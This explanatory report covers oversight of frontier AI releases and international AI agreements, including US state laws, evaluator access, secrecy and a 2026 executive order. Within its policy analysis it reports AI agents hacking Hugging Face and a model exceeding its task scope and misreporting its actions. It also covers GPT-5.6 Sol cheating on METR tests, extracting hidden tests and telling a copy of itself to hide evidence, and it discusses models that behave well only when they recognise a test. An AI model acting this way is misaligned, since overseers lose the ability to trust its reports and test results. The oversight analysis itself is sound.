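# Public and expert oversight of frontier AI releases and international AI agreements

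## Who decides now whether a frontier model is released or an AI agreement is signed?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.

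Private companies build most of the world's strongest AI models and largely decide when to release them. Governments have a role in some of these decisions, but it is often voluntary and confidential. A small number of ministers and officials handle AI agreements between governments. Both kinds of decision involve several steps, and different people can say no at different steps.

### Models, tests and rules

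A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, draft contracts and answer questions about viruses, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Which models count as frontier changes within months. Legislators need a more stable definition, so they have tended to set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose a "systemic risk".

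An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of the shelved model), describes all three kinds. To measure ability, experts had the model examine a hardened web browser, where it found unknown flaws and built a working attack from them. To study behaviour, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and left open a shortcut through the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. To test safeguards, models were sent requests meant to trick them into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and Sol 59%. All of these figures come from OpenAI itself.

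OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, that it treats a one-time test result as the least a model can do, because better tools or prompting may later bring out more. A low score therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability. After a high score, OpenAI looks for further evidence, such as attempts by human specialists to make the model misbehave, before it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold.

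That document is a safety framework, a developer's written rules on which safeguards each capability requires. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of these dangers except manipulation. For example, in biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second tier if it can give a novice real help in making a known threat, and the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

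OpenAI may release a model in a high tier, but its rules bar deployment if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds a level that OpenAI itself judges acceptable. The company also keeps an older set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, with levels named High and Critical. In November 2026, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying subscribers despite rating both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it responded to the ratings with more monitoring and stricter filters.

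The public mostly learns about this from the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI commits to publishing such details when a model launches. By then the decision to release it has already been made, and the commitment doesn't cover models that never launch, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Where a release can stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment ranges from letting a few partners use a model to giving away the model itself, so it makes sense to count five points at which a release can stop.

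The earliest decision point is training, which a developer can interrupt. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger runs until it had set stricter requirements for them. Engineers and executives make these decisions, and outsiders usually have no way of knowing that there is a decision to make.

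The next step is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. A model with strong hacking skills can do damage from inside the company if it acts without authorisation, even if no customer ever sees it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model does what its developers intend, that can block internal use. In August, before OpenAI had determined how dangerous Astra was, it also stopped internal activities that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

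Developers then often give selected partners access first. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations before subscribers and software developers, and OpenAI kept its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may submit a model to US federal agencies for review up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the agencies. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly considered making the reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House finalised the testing framework in August without making it public.

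Most people use "release" to mean public release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out the company's procedure for this step. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and recommends for or against deployment. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI says only that it "may" also ask outside experts. After a public release, the model still runs on computers that the developer controls, so the company can tighten the filters, block a user, or withdraw the model.

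The developer loses that control when it releases the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anybody with a copy can run the model on their own machines and try to strip out its safeguards. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving this as a reason for postponing a downloadable model in 2025, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A developer can at least partly correct a mistake made at any earlier step, but not a mistake made in releasing the weights.

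Several governments have set up public institutes to test frontier models. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can test a model before release and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot require the developer to hand the model over. According to Infobae, its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee in the autumn of 2026 that the institute cannot block the release of a model it considers dangerous, and added that it does not certify models.

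American law follows a similar pattern so far. *United States*, a survey of the rules by the lawyer Tam, finds voluntary arrangements at the federal level and several bills that Congress has not passed, some of which would require evaluation before deployment. The states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these state laws requires a developer to wait for a regulator's approval.

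Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. Developers do not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model. China comes closer to a licensing system. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before opening most generative AI services to the public.

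### How an international agreement comes about

An agreement between states can also be stopped at certain points, where nearly all the decision-makers are public officials. A binding treaty passes through six stages.

An international agreement begins with a mandate, in which a government decides to negotiate and tells its delegation what it may accept. In the United States and Britain, the executive sets the mandate without a vote in the legislature. In the EU, the Council, made up of the member states' governments, authorises the talks and can give the negotiator written directives. Diplomats and specialists from the ministries then negotiate the text, mostly in private. They decide whom to consult, and their choices about definitions and exceptions are hard to reopen afterwards.

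A minister or head of government then signs the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms, although the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

A state accepts a treaty as binding by ratifying it, and this stage is the legislature's main chance to intervene. A US president needs the agreement of two thirds of the senators present. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, repeatedly if necessary. Both votes are on a finished text. US presidents can also avoid the Senate vote by concluding an "executive agreement", which is how they make most of the country's international agreements.

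Once a treaty is in force, the parties need a way to verify that the others are complying. States may monitor each other with their own satellites and intelligence services, or they may admit inspectors from a common body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency under nuclear treaties. How much the inspectors may see depends on what each state has accepted. At the review stage, the parties meet to judge how the treaty is working and whether to change it. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do this every five years. Governments send the delegations to these meetings too.

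Many AI agreements skip part of this sequence because they are not binding. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies endorsed a declaration in Paris on the safety of frontier models. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the first governments to join, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere among the companies. The signatories promised to share information on serious incidents and to build a public repository of risk assessments, excluding sensitive information. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Such a declaration needs no ratification, so a government can join without asking its parliament. Companies can also sign it alongside states, which is unusual in treaty-making and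 gives developers a say in the wording of their own commitments.

### Who else could take part, and how far

Four kinds of body outside the companies and ministries could take part in these decisions. One is an expert panel, a standing group of specialists that advises but does not decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also advises, but it is not an outside panel because its members are OpenAI's own leaders. AISI is not one either, because it is part of the government, with its own staff and laboratory work.

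A parliamentary committee is a group of elected legislators who examine a field of policy, question witnesses and publish reports. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the House of Commons business committee that the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*.

Auditors, who examine a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, are about to become more common. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 with the US government, have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's systems, much like an employee's, and may look for problems that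 no standard mentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the first such arrangements at OpenAI, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators' access can extend to source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model.

The fourth body, a citizens' assembly, requires no expertise of its members. Organisers choose them by lot so that the group mirrors the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. The members typically meet over several weekends, hear witnesses from different sides, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. OpenAI's framework mentions outside experts and "other stakeholders" but does not provide for a citizens' assembly.

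Any of these bodies can have more or less influence on a given decision. Four levels are enough to tell the cases apart:

1. *Being informed.* The decision-maker tells the body what it has decided or is about to decide. Every reader of a system card is at this level.
2. *Giving advice.* The body states its view before the decision, and the decision-maker may disregard it without explanation. AISI is here when a developer lets it test a model in advance.
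3. *Being owed a reasoned answer.* The decision-maker has a duty to respond: it must follow the body's advice or publish its reasons for rejecting it. The British government comes near this when it replies, as it does by convention, to the reports of parliamentary committees. A company that such a report criticises owes no reply.
4. *Having to consent.* The decision cannot go ahead unless the body agrees. The US Senate has this power over treaties. Over the release of a model at OpenAI, the company's leadership has it.

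A body's level of power can vary from one decision to another, and it does not depend on how much the body can examine. AISI's staff can study an unreleased model closely but cannot stop its release. The Senate can block a treaty even if no senator has examined the technology it covers.

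## What must outsiders see to judge a frontier model, and how can they come to see it?

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. To check that number, outsiders need the requests, the answers, and the rule OpenAI used to distinguish refusals from partial answers. They need access to the model to find out whether a more patient attacker would have got further. They need the company's files, or an employee willing to talk, to learn whether OpenAI ran other tests with worse results.

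### What each kind of access can settle

At a minimum, outsiders have the developer's own summary, such as a launch post or an executive's answer to a committee. They can compare it with little besides the company's earlier statements and later events. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't refuse enough", but nobody could tell from that remark how often the model refused or what rate would have satisfied the company.

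A system card adds tests, scores and safeguards, so outsiders can check whether the developer tested for every danger listed in its own safety framework and whether a model rated High got the safeguards required for that rating. Readers still have to trust that the developer chose suitable tests and tried hard enough to draw out the model's best performance. They also have to trust that it reported every test, because a developer that ran ten tests and published eight would produce much the same card as one that ran only those eight.

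An outsider who has the raw results and transcripts (the full record of the testers' prompts and the model's responses and actions) can regrade the test. They can check the number of successes, spot a broken question, or notice that the model reached the right answer by a forbidden method. They cannot tell from the transcripts whether the developer left out some runs or whether customers will get the model that was tested.

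Outsiders have to query a model to investigate their own questions about it. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access. Querying gives auditors concrete evidence about the specific system, lets them devise new tests, and works on any model regardless of its design.

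Testers need both the version of the model that customers will use, to test the safeguards, and a version without safeguards, to test the model's underlying abilities. If the safeguards are on, a refusal shows that they worked, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around them. Even without safeguards, a low score may only mean that the tester's prompts were poor.

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors should also have white-box access, which means seeing the model's weights, its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and its gradients (measures of how small changes would alter its output). With gradients, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. With the weights, an auditor can train the model a little further to see what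 someone who stole it could make it do. Activations may give some idea of what the model is responding to, though researchers can so far interpret them only in part.

Researchers define "white-box" access differently, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code and the training procedure, while Casper and colleagues put code, documentation and data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". A reader who learns only that an audit was "white-box" therefore doesn't know what the auditor saw. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors must disclose their access and methods for others to be able to interpret their results.

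Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards its answer. A trace may contain a plan to get round a rule, even if the final answer doesn't mention the plan. But if a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to omit it from the trace without changing its behaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids such training. An outsider would need the training records to confirm this.

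Those records belong with the logs of internal use, the incident reports and the interviews with staff. Only these sources let outsiders check claims about the company's conduct, for instance that its monitoring works or that its leaders saw the worst results before they approved a release. No test score would have shown that, in the attack on Hugging Face, around 1,200 OpenAI agents found a message board and 700 of them joined in. Outsiders still have to trust that the files are complete and that employees speak frankly.

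### Three scores for one model

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR gave the model software tasks that take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the number of tasks at more than a hundred. METR wanted to find the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. This is not a measure of how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

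METR finds the horizon by fitting a falling curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length *t* at which p is one half. Long tasks matter most for a strong model because they show where its success rate falls.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. In one case it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests for that task. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The horizon then depends on how METR scores those attempts:

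| Cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about a quarter of a week |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | nearly two weeks |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range | nearly seven weeks |

The gap is so wide because of the long tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so every usable attempt on them must have involved cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gives the model zero on these tasks, while counting them as successes gives it full marks. Excluding them leaves very little data on where the curve falls, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

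Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. The model might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for finding an exploit, which is a real skill but not the one the task was meant to measure. Leaving the attempts out works only if the remaining tasks give a fair picture.

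Suppose a parliamentary committee had received only one of these figures. Given 11.3 hours, members would have concluded that Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, which is the comparison Transformer draws. Given 270 hours, they would have thought Sol could complete, half the time, a job that takes a person most of two months. The 71-hour figure falls between the two, but its interval runs from two days' work to several years'. METR considered none of the figures robust. Whichever figure it received, the committee would also have missed the cheating, which arguably matters more to a release decision than the horizon does.

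METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A committee that accepted METR's conclusion would therefore have been relying partly on OpenAI's evidence, received through METR.

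METR had far more access than most outsiders get. OpenAI let it query the final model and a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual guardrails), gave it raw reasoning traces, answered questions about key safety claims and described some internal incidents. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight the public can rely on.

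### When a model recognises the test

METR also observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, or hold back an ability. Either would make the test less useful for distinguishing a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one.

A behaviour test provides much less evidence if an untrustworthy model can recognise it. In an invented example, a trustworthy model passes the test 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20%, so a pass favours the trustworthy model by nearly five to one. If the untrustworthy model recognises the test nine times out of ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does, it passes 92% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). A pass then favours the trustworthy model by only 95 to 92, which is almost no evidence. A failure also becomes weaker evidence, because the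 untrustworthy model is now only 1.6 times as likely to fail as the trustworthy one (8% against 5%), down from 16 times (80% against 5%).

In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* could describe the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That assumption no longer looks safe, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that Sol often tried the shortcut through the security systems and Astra never did. OpenAI may have trained the habit away, or Astra may have been better at recognising the shortcut as a trap. The published figures fit both explanations, but the reasoning traces might help to tell which is right.

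METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and so would probably have caught something worse. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, Sol tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it means that behaviour in tests can't settle whether a model is safe. METR concludes that outsiders need deep access to the developer's internal systems, including its monitoring, which the usual testing before a release doesn't give them.

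### What companies publish and what the law obliges them to report

Most of what the public knows about frontier models comes from voluntary publication. Some of the published documents, such as METR's report, are very informative, but the developer decides what to publish and when. Testing institutes can see more because they can keep it confidential. For example, a developer may let the UK's AISI query an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but not show the results to anyone else. The public then depends on what the institute is willing and allowed to publish, which classification can limit further.

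State laws in California, New York and Illinois set a minimum for what frontier developers must publish, beyond which publication is voluntary. California's minimum is low, as AGORA's copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows. A large frontier developer, one with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish its safety framework and follow it. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not give anyone outside the company a right to see transcripts or query the model.

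Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. Companies can therefore share a model with testers without having to publish a report. They also don't have to publish one for a model they shelve before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

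New York's RAISE Act copies much of this, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also goes further in several places, as the text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page shows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
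| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer may set another reasonable one | State office must agree to any other schedule |
| Passing on internal-use summaries | No express provision | Office may send them to other government bodies |
| First yearly report to legislators | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
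| Further reporting duties | Need new legislation | Office may consider adding them by regulation |

Both states' yearly reports will give legislators only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. The last difference in the table may prove the largest, because New York's new office could ask for better evidence without another act of the legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. So far, the approach relies much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues say that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

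The Hugging Face attack showed the second problem. Mission Local reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) that Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and one requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI, a legal research group, finds in a commentary that only the remaining category could apply to the attack. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that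 shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the attack may have met one or more of these conditions, but an incident must meet all of them, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) lists these changes as outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, and reports on a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The state published its recommendations on 18 November, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*,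 but they are still proposals for legislation. Newsom has also signed two laws on independent AI audits.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require developers to test their models, publish reports and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission demand information directly from developers.

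### What staff can disclose, and to whom

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, such as unpublished tests or warnings that managers ignored. They may lose a great deal by doing so. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

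SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. It protects certain employees who report a violation of the act, or who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This shift in the burden of proof is valuable because employers rarely admit to retaliation.

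But the protection is narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify. The act covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and its definition doesn't mention contractors or former staff. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact for reporting violations. That law may not help if the danger is real but nobody has broken a rule.

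The act also limits who may receive the disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It leaves out journalists, legislators, expert panels and outside evaluators. SB 53's special protection therefore does not cover public warnings, such as the kind Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give, or that of the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, saying, as CalMatters reported, that the technology could "kill all humans". Such a warning can set off a political reaction, as his did, but without documents it gives outsiders little to check.

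The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. U.S. senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

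European rules are broader in some respects. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects contractors, former workers and, under certain conditions, people who go public. British employment law protects workers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest by disclosing a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. It can also protect workers who tell the press, but the conditions are much stricter than for telling an employer or a regulator.

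## What is kept secret, by whom and on what grounds?

The reason for keeping information about a frontier model secret partly determines how much an employee, an evaluator or an official may tell the public. Companies and governments give four main reasons: trade secrets, dangerous information, national security and diplomatic confidentiality. They often give several of these reasons for withholding the same document, so a critic who successfully challenges one may still not get to read it.

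### Four grounds for secrecy

Developers withhold some information by claiming it as a trade secret. In American law, information qualifies if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. A training method easily qualifies, and a customer list often does. A bad test result has a weaker claim, because a competitor could use it to embarrass the company but not to build anything. The protection lasts until the secret gets out. A regulator with the power to demand information can usually see a trade secret but not publish it. Under California's SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without giving the secret away, and keep the full text for five years. The act gives readers no way to contest a redaction.

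Developers, testing institutes and independent researchers all hold back dangerous information, such as a working attack on hospital software or a prompt that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards. How long it stays dangerous depends on whether the problem can be fixed, and how quickly. The details of a software flaw do little harm once users have installed a patch, so security researchers often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing them. Instructions for making a virus more lethal may stay dangerous for decades. Whoever holds the information normally decides whether it is too dangerous to share, and a sceptic who hasn't seen it can't easily prove that it isn't.

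Governments can keep information secret on national security grounds by classifying it. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* sets out the conditions in Executive Order 13526, which governs classification in the United States. The government must own, produce or control the information, and it must fall into one of the listed categories. An authorised official must decide to classify it and judge that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. If the National Security Agency, the US agency for electronic espionage and code-breaking, tests a model, the results can meet these conditions. A developer's own results normally don't, even if they raise the same security concerns.

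US officials should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, and they may not classify it to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They must set a date for the secrecy to end, normally within 25 years. Anyone can ask for a review or sue for a document's release, and a judge may read the document in private, but judges rarely overrule the government's prediction that release would cause harm.

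Foreign ministries cite diplomatic confidence to withhold what they might concede in a negotiation and what other governments have told them privately. The need to hide a negotiating position mostly ends with the negotiation. Information from another government may stay secret much longer, because that government might share less in future if its confidences were published. The American classification order presumes that disclosing such information does damage. In Britain, if a department refuses a request on this ground, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who weighs the harm to international relations against the public interest in disclosure.

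### What the order of June 2026 made secret

President Trump signed the executive order behind the American review of frontier models on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the word "classified" once, where it requires officials to build "a classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

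A separate clause, which doesn't mention classification, calls for officials to design the voluntary framework for early government access and for jointly choosing "trusted partners". Developers can also use the framework to ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, so the order also protects developers' trade secrets.

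The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it, and the public may have to wait weeks longer. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR.

The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so the order covers fewer models than the phrase "frontier model" suggests. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also describes the scheme as voluntary in form but treats the choice of the NSA to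 run the tests as significant.

Developers still had reason to take the invitation seriously. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, states that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to a worldwide suspension of public access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models within ninety minutes. The complaint adds that the department relied on an export-control power never before used to control access to an AI model. At first, Mythos 5 returned only to "trusted partners" designated by government agencies, which did not publish the partners' names or their reasons for choosing them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

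### A framework for a few companies

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House briefed a group of companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen any details before that meeting. It added that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. The Next Web reported that the briefing had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers.

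Critics from both parties objected. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, and four Democratic colleagues complained that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The right-leaning Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argued that the government was favouring a handful of large companies, which could prepare for standards their competitors hadn't seen.

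On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, led the appeal. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) quotes the appeal's central claim, that the government has "a fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of the process. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

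Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a narrower objection, telling CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This is hard to rebut on security grounds, because a hacker might learn something from the NSA's tests but not from a memo on which statute lets the White House run the review.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check whether the government found a problem or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

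### Sixty pages, none of them released

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the rules under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and lets agencies refuse under nine exemptions. The group wrote to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the participants' names, and how officials decide who gets access to a model. It said it was not seeking classified information, including the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

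Protect Democracy argued that it needed the records quickly, because companies release new models every few weeks or months and the information could be stale by the end of an ordinary lawsuit. It also wanted legislators to know the terms of GOLD EAGLE before they voted on extending the legal protections the programme relied on. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse, launched by the government under the June order, where companies and agencies pool information about software flaws. The protections cover companies that share such information and were due to expire on 30 September.

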